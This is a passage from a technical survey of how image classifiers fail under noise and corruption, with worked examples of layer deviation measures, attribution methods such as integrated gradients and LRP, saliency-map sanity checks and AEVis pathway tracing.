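The method lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, but also lowered its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. On ImageNet-C-bar, a benchmark designed to differ from ImageNet-C, the error fell only from 79.4 to 78.2. When the network already used AugMix, the method lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 4.7 but raised it on ImageNet-C-bar by 0.6. Some of the benefit may therefore come from choosing filters with noise that resembles the test corruptions. The results for individual corruptions fit this explanation. With the modern training recipe, the error fell from 67.5 to 57.0 for Gaussian noise but rose from 48.8 to 52.5 for fog.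 But pixelation improved even more than noise, although it does not obviously resemble the noise used to choose the filters.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from stability. In a ResNet-18, selecting stable filters without making altered copies raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 32.9% to 33.5%, while the full method reached 34.8%. Selecting filters by plain distance instead of CKA raised accuracy on corrupted images to 36.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 69.2% to 67.4%.

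### Early layers or late layers

*Suppress and Diversify* recommends making the repair early. The method helped most when applied to the first stage of the ResNet-18. Applying it to the last stage reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 32.9% in the unmodified network to 30.6%. Clean accuracy also fell, to 66.5%, so flipping and freezing late filters may do more harm than flipping and freezing early ones. The experiment shows where this repair works, which is not necessarily where the failure arises.

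Other studies point to later layers. Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, made Grad-CAM heat maps for every convolutional layer of VGG-16. They computed the cosine similarity between the map for a clean ImageNet photograph and the map for an adversarial version of it, then repeated this with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the adversarial perturbation. Adversarial perturbations changed the maps more than random noise did. The maps generally changed more in deeper layers, and those for the first layers of the fourth and fifth blocks changed most.

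They called a layer "compromised" if its similarity was below the median for Gaussian noise. In a shorter conference version, based on 93 adversarial images, Renkhoff and colleagues put the chance of compromising a layer at 40% for the standard attack and 80% for one twice as strong. But by this definition Gaussian noise itself compromises a layer about half the time, so 40% doesn't indicate unusual disturbance. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding that adversarial images had lower median similarity in most layers. In the full version, an attack at a quarter of the standard strength changed the maps about as much as one at double strength, and the paper contains no explanation for this. The network misclassified some adversarial images even though no layer was compromised, so an error can occur without a large change in a heat map.

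Gao and colleagues found that the gains in retrained transformers began in the middle-to-late layers. Among images whose correct class became the top prediction at some layer, it did so at an earlier layer in the retrained networks. The effect was stronger for blur than for noise.

Part of the disagreement comes from normalisation. In this invented example, noise changes the pixels by a total length of 40.

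| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the clean activations | 20 | 50 |
| Layer deviation | 6 | 10 |
| Deviation ÷ change in pixels | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Deviation ÷ length of clean activations | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Typical distance between two clean photographs | 24 | 20 |
| Deviation ÷ that distance | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The late layer changed more according to the first and third ratios, but the early layer changed more according to the second. Dividing by the change in pixels does not make layers comparable, because that change is the same for every layer. For a classifier, it is usually best to divide by the distance between photographs, which shows how far noise moved the image relative to the differences that the layer normally represents. Photographs can also differ in ways unrelated to their class, so even this ratio does not prove that the noise did harm.

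Later layers also inherit the errors of earlier ones. If every layer enlarges the relative deviation by 20%, it will be about five times as large after nine layers, and the last layer will look worst even though all of them amplified the deviation equally. The increase from one layer to the next is therefore more informative than the total. With relative deviations of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.21 and 0.25, the fourth layer is the one to investigate because the deviation triples there, although the fifth has the largest total. The fourth layer may still only have amplified a harmful change that the first one introduced. Testing this requires an intervention, such as restoring a layer's clean activations during the noisy run.

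Finally, a large change in the activations does not necessarily weaken the evidence for a class. Renkhoff and colleagues found the biggest changes in the deeper layers of VGG-16, while Fiorentinos found that the deeper layers of the same architecture separated the classes best under noise. The two studies used different images and disturbances, but both findings could hold in a single network.

### Changes that the output ignores

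A last hidden layer with only two units shows how this can happen. Let their activations be h₁ and h₂, and let the logits be 2h₁ + h₂ for the correct class and h₁ + 2h₂ for its rival. The margin is then h₁ − h₂. Two noisy copies of the same photograph might give these results:

| | Activations | Deviation | Cosine similarity | Logits | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3, 1) | 0 | 1 | 7 and 5 | 2 |
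| First noisy copy | (−1, −3) | 5.7 | −0.60 | −5 and −7 | 2 |
| Second noisy copy | (1.8, 2.2) | 1.7 | 0.85 | 5.8 and 6.2 | −0.4 |

By both measures, the first copy is much further from the clean image, but its margin is unchanged and its prediction is right. The second copy moved less than a third as far, and its prediction is wrong. The margin stays the same along one direction, in which the two activations rise or fall together. An analyst could not have found this harmless change by looking for a unit that the output does not use, because both units affect both logits.

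The fix at the last layer is to measure only the part of the change that affects the margin. If w is the difference between the two classes' weights, here (1, −1), the margin changes by (ĥ − h) · w. This is 0 for the first copy and −2.4 for the second, the whole drop in its margin from 2 to −0.4.

The same reasoning covers repeated noise draws. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) treats a network as approximately linear near an image. Gaussian pixel noise then produces normally distributed activations, and the difference between two class scores has variance

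σ² wᵀMw

where M describes how strongly the network spreads pixel noise in each direction of the layer. In the two-unit example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 along the direction that the margin ignores and 0.5 along w. The margin then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and only 0.2% of noisy copies are wrong. If the two spreads change places, the standard deviation of the margin rises to 4.2 and 32% are wrong. The average squared deviation of the layer is identical in the two cases.

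In some vision transformers, the first layer can remove certain noise completely. A colour patch 32 pixels square contains 3,072 numbers. If the first layer turns these into 768, the pixels can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without changing that layer's output. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) constructs noise from such directions, and adding this noise to any image leaves the prediction the same. The change ratio of every unit is then zero, however strong the noise looks to a person.

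Intermediate layers have no fixed w, because the effect of a change in their activations depends on the nonlinear layers that follow. The analyst can estimate this effect from the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the layer's deviation gives a first estimate of how much the noise changes the margin, but this estimate becomes unreliable when the noise is strong enough to switch many later units on or off.

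## Dividing a wrong prediction among pixels and layers

An attribution method divides a classifier's output, or a change in that output, among pixels or internal units. The simplest method for a noisy image multiplies each gradient by the deviation, but it is unreliable when the noise is strong. The better-known methods handle strong noise in different ways, and some of them measure something else. The differences are easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

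### A network with two units

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the network has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

margin = 2h₁ − 3h₂

ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. Unit h₁ supports the correct class and h₂ supports its rival. Noise changes both pixels:

| | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
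| Noisy | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The margin changes by −1.7 and the prediction becomes wrong. The margin is a weighted sum of the units, so each unit's share of this change is the change in the unit multiplied by its weight. Unit h₁ falls by 0.7 and has a weight of 2, so it accounts for −1.4. Unit h₂ rises by 0.1 and has a weight of −3, so it accounts for −0.3.

The pixels need one more step. Both units stay on throughout, so the margin changes by 2 − 3 = −1 for each unit of x₁ and by −2 − 3 = −5 for each unit of x₂. The noise lowered x₁ by 0.3, which contributed +0.3, and raised x₂ by 0.4, which contributed −2.0. The contributions can also be split by route:

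| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| x₂ | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Total | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.7 |

The noise on x₂ raised h₂ and the noise on x₁ lowered it. Each effect was at least three times as large as what remained after they partly cancelled, so an analyst who looked only at the units would think h₂ hardly mattered.

A plain gradient map would show only the rates, −1 and −5. It marks the pixels where a small change would affect the output, including any that the noise didn't change. It can also miss a pixel whose change did affect the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. If x changes from 0 to 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the map gives x no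 credit.

### Integrated gradients from the clean image

Suppose instead that the clean image is (0.6, 0.2). The pixels sum to less than 1, so h₂ is off and the margin is 0.8. With the same noisy image as before, the margin changes by −1.5. The gradients at the clean image, 2 and −2, give an estimated change of −0.6, and those at the noisy image, −1 and −5, give −2.1. Both estimates are wrong because h₂ switches on partway between the two images.

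Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for this problem. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image x′ to the image x being explained:

contribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line

Here F is the output to be divided. In the example, h₂ is off for the first 40% of the line and on for the other 60%, so the average rate is 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2 for x₁ and −2 − 0.6 × 3 = −3.8 for x₂. Multiplying these rates by the changes of 0.1 and 0.4 gives +0.02 and −1.52, which sum to −1.5.

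Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, for any standard network, the contributions add up to the change in the output, F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that each contribution can therefore be read as a portion of that change.

The result depends on the baseline, which is supposed to represent the absence of the cause. For ordinary image recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, on which the network's score for a class is close to zero. For a noise failure, the suspected cause is the noise, and its absence is the clean image. With the clean image x as the baseline, the noisy image x̂ as the endpoint and the margin as F,

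sum of contributions = margin(x̂) − margin(x)

which is exactly the lost margin. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) makes a related point. If the baseline gets a different label from the image, attribution amounts to finding the features that change the decision.

A black baseline would explain the difference between the noisy image's margin and that of a black image, rather than the effect of the noise. In the first example, it gives +0.92 to x₁ and −1.62 to x₂, which sum to that difference, −0.7. It can also miss a pixel that caused the error. If impulse noise turns a white pixel black, that pixel equals the baseline, so its contribution is zero however much harm the change did. *Natias* (2024), a method for hiding messages in images, uses a nearby baseline instead of a black one because its pixel changes are tiny compared with the distance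 to black.

The clean baseline has another advantage for additive noise. The images on the line between the clean photograph and the noisy one contain weaker versions of the same noise, so the network's behaviour on them is relevant. Similarly, the image halfway to a foggy photograph shows the same scene in thinner fog. Blur is less convenient, because the halfway image is a sharp picture overlaid with a blurred one, which differs from a mildly blurred picture. One variant of the method follows a path of increasing blur instead.

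In practice, a program estimates the average from gradients at a limited number of points, typically 20 to 300. With only four evenly spaced points, the second example gives +0.05 and −1.40, which sum to −1.35, so 10% of the loss is missing.

A pixel map made this way is grainy because each contribution is multiplied by the noise at that pixel, which has a random sign. Totals over regions are more useful. Because the contributions add up, an analyst can sum them separately over the object and the background to report how much of the lost margin falls in each.

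### The same loss at every layer

The method also works on a layer inside the network, with the layer's clean activations as the baseline, its noisy activations as the endpoint, and the rest of the network as F. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies integrated gradients to feature maps in this way but uses a baseline of zeros. In a ResNet, the layer's activations have to include what the shortcut carries, or the attributions will miss part of the loss.

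By completeness, the contributions sum to the same lost margin at every layer, so the total can't identify which layer caused the error. In the two-unit network, the contributions sum to −1.7 for both the pixels and the hidden units. An analyst can still learn how the lost margin is distributed within each layer, for instance whether a few feature maps account for most of it.

Grad-CAM, which earlier sections used as a ready-made tool, gives a coarser picture of one layer. For each feature map A_k, it averages the gradient of a class's logit over all positions to get a weight α_k. It then computes

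map = ReLU(Σ α_k A_k)

and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The final ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. That makes sense for explaining why a network chose a label, but a lost margin consists mostly of negative contributions, which the ReLU would delete.

A small change turns Grad-CAM into a division of the lost margin. In a ResNet-50, the last stage has 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions. The network averages each map over its 49 positions and computes the logits from the averages. If w_k is the difference between the two classes' weights for map k, the contribution of position p is

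(1/49) Σ w_k (Â_k,p − A_k,p)

where A and Â are the clean and noisy activations. The 49 contributions sum exactly to the lost margin, and no gradient is needed. Each position corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the enlarged map, but its activations can depend on pixels far outside that square, so the map locates the damage only roughly.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backward from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit then passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

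R_i = Σ_k (a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk) R_k

Here a_i is the activation of input i, w_ik is its weight in unit k, and R_k is the relevance of unit k. The relevance in each layer must sum to the output, which Bach and colleagues describe as a conservation law. They warn that conservation alone does not make a result meaningful. A rule that distributed relevance in proportion to absolute size would satisfy the law, yet every input would appear to support the prediction.

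For the noisy image in the first example, h₁ starts with a relevance of 0.2 and h₂ with −0.9. The inputs to h₁ are 0.7 and −0.6, which sum to 0.1, so x₁ gets 7 times h₁'s relevance and x₂ gets −6 times. The inputs to h₂ are 0.7, 0.6 and the constant −1 (the bias), which sum to 0.3.

| | From h₁ | From h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +1.4 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| x₂ | −1.2 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Bias | 0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
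| Total | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 |

Relevance propagation counts x₁ against the correct class, whereas integrated gradients from the clean image counted it in favour. Both are right, because a bright x₁ lowers the margin. Its remaining value of 0.7 therefore counts against the correct class, but the noise darkened x₁, which raised the margin. The relevance scores explain why the noisy margin is −0.7 without taking the clean image into account, so they would mislead someone who wants to know what the noise did.

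One fix is to run LRP on both images and subtract the results. The clean image gives −1.0, −1.0 and +3.0, so the differences are +0.3, −2.0 and 0, the same as before. Subtraction works here only because no unit switched on or off. In the second example, where h₂ switched on, it assigns −1.9 to x₁, −2.6 to x₂ and +3.0 to a bias that did not change.

The basic rule also fails if a unit's inputs sum to zero, because it then divides by zero. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue classifiers, used this rule with ε = 1 in the classification layer. Adding ε makes some relevance disappear. With ε = 0.1 in the hidden layer of the first example, x₁ gets −0.875, x₂ gets −1.95 and the bias gets +2.25, which sum to −0.575 instead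 of −0.7.

DeepLIFT, a related method, propagates differences from a reference image, so it is better suited to comparison with a clean photograph. But *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that DeepLIFT and LRP can depend on how a network is built, so two networks that give identical outputs for every image may receive different attributions. Integrated gradients avoids this because it uses only the gradients of the function the network computes.

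### More than one correct division

The same change in a function's output between two images can be divided in several reasonable ways. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the minimum of x₁ and x₂ as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), which raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the straight line between the two points. Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages over every order in which the inputs could change, give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

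The same ambiguity affects real failures. In the earlier example of noise on an object and its background, background noise alone lowered the margin by 0.8, object noise alone by 1.1, and both together by 2.5. Shapley values would split the extra 0.6 equally and report 1.1 for the background and 1.4 for the object. Those figures add up to the full 2.5 but don't show that part of the loss needed both. The four original margins do, so an analyst with only a few regions to compare should report them instead.

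Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They organise the methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path, the perturbations used and the quantity conserved between layers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. When noise causes a wrong prediction, the clean image serves as the reference, which removes one large source of disagreement but leaves the other four choices open.

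### Maps that survive random weights

A map can look convincing just because it resembles the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by randomising a network's weights or the labels of its training data and computing the maps again. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomised reflects the photograph and reveals little about the classifier. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, report that some of the methods tested produced attractive maps that were insensitive to the model or the data. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compare those methods to edge detectors.

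Multiplying a gradient by the pixel's value makes this more likely, because a bright object on a dark background stays visible whatever the gradient is. The clean baseline removes that effect but introduces a similar one, because each contribution is now multiplied by the noise. If the noise covers only the background, the map will be confined to the background even with random weights. The test therefore has to compare the signed totals for each region before and after randomisation, rather than the map's appearance.

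In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added the same constant to every image of a handwritten digit. They then made a second network with the same weights as the original but with first-layer biases that cancelled the constant, so both networks gave the same outputs. Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zeros and identical maps with a black image as the baseline. When the added constant was a picture of a checkered box, the maps differed with the black image too, and the box appeared in the map.

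Integrated gradients with the clean image as baseline passes this test for any such constant, because the constant is in both the clean and the noisy image and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This matters because preprocessing for ImageNet subtracts an average colour, so a baseline of zeros is a grey image in one program and a black one in another.

### Maps that change when the prediction does not

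Other tests check for the opposite fault, a map that changes too easily. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measured the largest change in a map, relative to the change in the image, within a small neighbourhood of that image. In one case they made a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog. A ResNet classified both versions as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two gradient maps were strikingly different. Because they had searched for the worst perturbation, this example doesn't show how much maps usually change. But ordinary Gaussian noise also changed their maps for handwritten digits considerably, while the predicted probability barely changed.

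Dombrowski and colleagues measured the usual case. They added weak Gaussian noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and computed the correlation between each clean map and its noisy version. As the noise grew from 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel range, the correlation fell much faster than accuracy did. At 2.5% the correlations were:

| Method | Ordinary network | Smoother network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
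| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass. The LRP here mostly used a rule that ignores negative weights, so its score may not apply to LRP with the basic or epsilon rule.

Comparing a correlation with accuracy exaggerates the problem somewhat, because accuracy can stay constant while many margins shrink, and a map should respond to that shrinking. High stability also doesn't prove quality. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, many methods that propagate modified signals backward fail the random-weight test, and the two most stable methods in the table are of that general kind.

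*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) makes the second point by using a constant map, which doesn't depend on the image, as a control. Noise with σ = 0.03 reordered the pixels of three gradient-based maps almost arbitrarily, while the constant map stayed the same. The study also tested how well each map predicted the effect of disturbing the image. The constant controls had an error of about 1.1 to 1.2. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was only slightly worse at 1.22, but integrated gradients had an error of 3.31. Predicting worse than a constant map is a more serious failing than instability, which can be excusable. This result comes from 184 images and one detection task.

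### Ten methods on medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They tested ten methods on eight networks, using chest X-rays and images of skin lesions and retinas. They disturbed the images with lower contrast, JPEG compression, speckle noise, and attacks designed to change the map without changing the label.

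Lower contrast gives the clearest evidence because it hardly affected accuracy. ConvNeXt remained 93% accurate on skin images, but its Grad-CAM maps for clean and low-contrast images had an average structural similarity of only 0.60, where 1 means identical. Results for the stronger corruptions are harder to interpret because some predictions changed, and their maps should have changed too. JPEG compression, for example, lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 91% to 77%.

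The ranking of methods depended on how the study measured similarity. Besides structural similarity, it used the plain distance between two maps and a measure of agreement that first blurs the maps slightly, so that highlighting a neighbouring pixel counts as nearly the same. These are the results for skin images under JPEG compression:

| Network and method | Agreement (higher is better) | Structural similarity (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
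|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.9 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.6 |
| Vision transformer, AttnLRP | 0.59 | 0.76 | 11.7 |
| Vision transformer, LibraGrad | 0.79 | 0.42 | 71.2 |

Grad-CAM++ scores better than SmoothGrad on two measures and much worse on the third. Plain distance may favour methods that highlight small areas, because a broad bright region has more pixels that can differ.

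Repetto and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks. But on the ResNet-50, its distance was almost the same under lower contrast (9.5), JPEG compression (9.6) and speckle noise (9.6), although accuracy fell from 90% to 73% across these conditions. SmoothGrad uses random draws, so two runs on the same image would differ somewhat, and part of the measured change may come from this randomness. Running SmoothGrad twice on each clean image would show how large that part is.

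The study is also limited for noise analysis because it kept only positive attributions, which point to evidence for the predicted class. It did not test whether evidence against a class is equally unstable.

The type of disturbance also matters. In a 2026 malaria study, whose title also begins *Beyond accuracy*, severe Gaussian noise and black and white specks altered the maps substantially, while severe blur had less effect.

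### Settings that change the map

Some methods give different answers for the same image and network. Bansal and colleagues tested seven methods for this on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. LIME, which hides random sets of image segments and records the classifier's scores, often produced a different map when they changed only the random seed.

Occlusion slides a grey or black patch over the image and records how much the score falls at each position. Bansal and colleagues tried it on a tennis ball 84 pixels wide against a black background. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because hiding a small part of the ball hardly changed the score. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. On photographs, changing the width of a 53-pixel patch by one pixel barely altered the map, but the map's measured accuracy at locating the object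 varied by about 10%.

Averaging over many images hid much of this sensitivity. A method can therefore have a reliable published average score and still give an arbitrary map for the photograph an analyst is investigating.

Evidence on the choice of baseline is more mixed. *Visual-TCAV* compared its baseline of zeros with an average feature map and with random noise, across three networks and seven layers, and found its results largely unaffected. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines. For EVA-02, a vision transformer, five single-colour baselines scored between 0.537 and 0.538 on a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels, where lower is better. A baseline made by shuffling blocks of the image scored 0.659. The effects also differed between networks, so a baseline that works well for one may not work well for another.

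### Smoothing the map or the network

The usual remedy for instability is averaging. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each and returns the mean. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies, with σ at 5 to 20% of the pixel range. The paper says it is unclear whether the grain in a raw map reflects real features of the model or a defect of the method.

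Smoothing also has side effects. Bansal and colleagues found that averaging more copies made a ResNet's map more similar to that of a separately trained, adversarially robust ResNet. The similarity rose by up to 40% on average, although the two networks were quite different. Kindermans and colleagues add that SmoothGrad has the same faults as whatever method it averages.

A more basic problem with using SmoothGrad to explain a noise failure is that it adds more noise to the noisy image the analyst wants to explain. If the network misclassifies only a few noisy copies of a photograph, it may correctly classify most of the copies that SmoothGrad averages over. The smoothed map would then describe the network's typical behaviour near the image and not the failure.

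In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) add a guarantee to maps by adapting the voting scheme that certifies a classifier's label. They mark the highest-ranked pixels in 100 noisy copies of an image and certify a pixel if it gets the same mark in enough of them. Across 12 methods and five ImageNet networks, LRP and RISE, which hides random parts of the image, gave the best balance of stability and accuracy. Most other methods that work backward to the pixels had almost no certifiable pixels. Two of them had a large number in the last layer of a ResNet-18, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image.

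The guarantee covers perturbations shorter than 0.10. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 is nearly 400 times that length, so a map's certified stability in this tiny neighbourhood can't be used to assess the difference between the clean map and the noisy one.

Another explanation is that the network itself makes the maps unstable. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that a gradient map can change by no more than the network's maximum curvature times the distance between the original and altered images. The smoother network in their table was trained in a way that reduces curvature, and every method was more stable on it. Bansal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also had more stable gradient maps. When random noise was added to the image, the rank correlation between the new and original maps was about 36 times as high as for ordinary networks. LIME and occlusion maps were not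 consistently more stable on these networks, probably because the training covered small pixel changes but not missing patches.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that adversarial training made maps steadier under input noise but raised the ratio of the change in the maps to the change in the logits. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the ratio rose from 11.0 to 13.1. Adversarial training also makes the logits change less, which raises the ratio even if the maps are steadier. Blurring the feature maps after the first block lowered the ratio to 11.8 on Fashion-MNIST, but barely changed it on CIFAR-10, from 2.55 to 2.54.

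In the study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision gave maps from the ordinary networks an average trust rating of 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for both robust versions. People prefer clean-looking maps, but a higher rating doesn't show that a map is more accurate. The robust networks also classified clean images less accurately. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with the added blurring. These results are useful for choosing which network to train, but not for explaining a failure of the network already in use, because a steadier map from another network explains only that other network.

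### Whether a map should change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. Someone studying the objects in the photographs needs the features that the model uses consistently, but someone debugging the model wants to trace an output back to its inputs, so the map should include unstable artefacts.

In the second example, the gradients change from 2 and −2 to −1 and −5 when h₂ switches on. This change helps debug the failure because the noise harmed the prediction through h₂, and a map that stayed the same would have missed it. It makes more sense to require stability of the analyst's conclusion than of the map. If background noise accounts for most of the lost margin in one failed copy, the analyst should check that it also does so in most other failed copies before concluding that background noise is the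 problem for this photograph.

This defence applies when a map changes because the network's computation has changed, but not when the map changes because of a different random seed or a patch one pixel wider. It also depends on the map tracking the computation accurately, which the poor predictions in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* give reason to doubt.

### Checks before trusting a map

The easiest check is to add up the contributions, which should equal the lost margin. If they don't, the analyst should use more points along the line until the gap is small, say under 1%. This catches coding errors and crude approximation but not a poor choice of method, because many different divisions have the correct sum.

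The next step is the random-weight test on the same pair of images. If the totals for the object and the background are much the same with random weights, the map reflects where the noise is and not how the network responded to it. A related control compares each region's share of the lost margin with its share of the noise. If the background covers three-quarters of the image and accounts for three-quarters of the lost margin, the analyst has learned little from the map. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* reports a similar problem in its test of whether maps pointed to edited areas. No real method beat the best trivial control, because most edits were near the centre.

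The analyst should repeat the calculation with other settings and other noise draws, including the usual control, an equally noisy copy that the network classifies correctly. A second method with different assumptions is also worth running if it divides the same quantity. Disagreement between integrated gradients from the clean image and LRP on the noisy image alone would be uninformative, because they divide different quantities and are expected to differ.

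Any published map should come with the function it divides, the baseline, the path and the settings, in line with Sarpong and Commey's reporting recommendations. It should also keep its negative values.

Even a map that passes every check does not show what would happen if one pixel were restored. In the second example, integrated gradients gives x₁ a contribution of +0.02, suggesting that the noise there helped slightly. Yet restoring x₁ to its clean value of 0.6 in the noisy image raises the margin from −0.7 to −0.6, so the noise on x₁ was lowering the margin at that point. The results differ because integrated gradients averages the gradient along the whole line from the clean image to the noisy one, while restoring a pixel tests the network only at the noisy end. To conclude that some part of the image or network caused the error, the analyst has to change that part and run the network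 again.

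## Tracing the internal units that carry a wrong prediction

Attribution can show that a handful of feature maps in one layer account for most of the lost margin, but not why those maps failed. The fault may have started several layers earlier. To follow it back, an analyst can reduce the network to a critical pathway, a small set of internal units that is enough to produce the prediction. The analyst then compares the pathways of the clean image and the disturbed one. (*Suppress and Diversify* uses "pathway" differently, for the route through units that noise hardly changes, whether or not a given prediction depends on them.)

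The best-known tool for tracing the units behind a wrong prediction is AEVis, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2018 and Cao and colleagues extended in 2020. Its designers worked with two experts from a team that had won two competitions for attacking image classifiers. An analyst could also run AEVis on a grainy photograph, but both papers report results only for adversarial perturbations.

### The fewest feature maps that keep a prediction

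AEVis searches for the smallest set of feature maps that gives nearly the same prediction when all the others are switched off. It selects whole maps because a large network has far too many single units to search. For an image x, it minimises

(p(x) − p(x; F))² + λ|F|

Here p(x) is the full network's prediction, p(x; F) is the prediction using only the maps in the set F, |F| is the number of maps in F, and λ is the penalty for each map kept.

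Suppose p is the probability of "panda", the full network gives 0.90, and λ is 0.001. Keeping 40 maps might give 0.88, for a loss of 0.0004 + 0.04 = 0.0404. Keeping 30 might give 0.80, for a loss of 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. The search would narrowly select the 30 maps, but halving λ would make it select the 40. The pathway therefore depends on λ as well as on the network and the image.

A single layer of 2,048 maps has 2²⁰⁴⁸ subsets, too many for any program to try. AEVis therefore multiplies each map's activations by a gate, a number between 0 (which removes the map) and 1 (which leaves it unchanged). The sum of the gates replaces the number of maps in the formula. The formula's value now changes smoothly as the gates change, so gradient descent can adjust them while the network's weights stay fixed.

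The gates come from distillation-guided routing, which Yulong Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018. In distillation, one network learns to reproduce another's output. Here the gated network learns to reproduce the full network's output for one image, while a penalty pushes the gates towards zero.

The 2018 version of AEVis used a faster approximation. It treated each layer separately and estimated the effect of the gates from a single gradient:

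p(x) − p(x; z) ≈ Σ (1 − z_j) a_j · ∂p/∂a_j

where a_j holds the activations of map j and z_j is its gate. Closing a gate completely is a large change, so this estimate has the same weakness as other uses of a single gradient. The 2020 version optimises the gates of all layers together, which takes a few minutes.

### Pulling the pathways together

Networks often contain several feature maps that do nearly the same job. Cao and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 and extracted two equally good pathways for one photograph of a deer, each containing a different map that detects a deer's head. If the search picks one of these maps for the clean image and the other for the attacked image, the pathways look different even though the network processed the deer's head in the same way.

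To reduce this randomness, the 2020 version adds a term to the cost for image i:

γ Σ ‖z^j − z^i‖

The sum runs over the images whose pathways AEVis has already extracted, z^j and z^i are the lists of gates for two images, and γ sets the strength of the pull. When two maps are interchangeable, the search now tends to select the one already in use. Cao and colleagues extract the pathways one at a time, for example starting with the attacked image, because solving for them all at once made it hard to preserve every prediction.

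A typical analysis compares three images: the attacked panda, the clean panda (the source) and an ordinary photograph of the wrongly predicted class, such as a monkey (the target). In the early layers, the attacked panda's pathway should resemble the clean panda's, since their pixels are almost the same. In later layers it diverges from the clean panda's pathway, and near the output it merges with the monkey's. AEVis draws the pathways as three curves, with the distance between them showing how much they differ at each layer, so the analyst can see where they separate and meet.

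### From one feature map back to earlier layers

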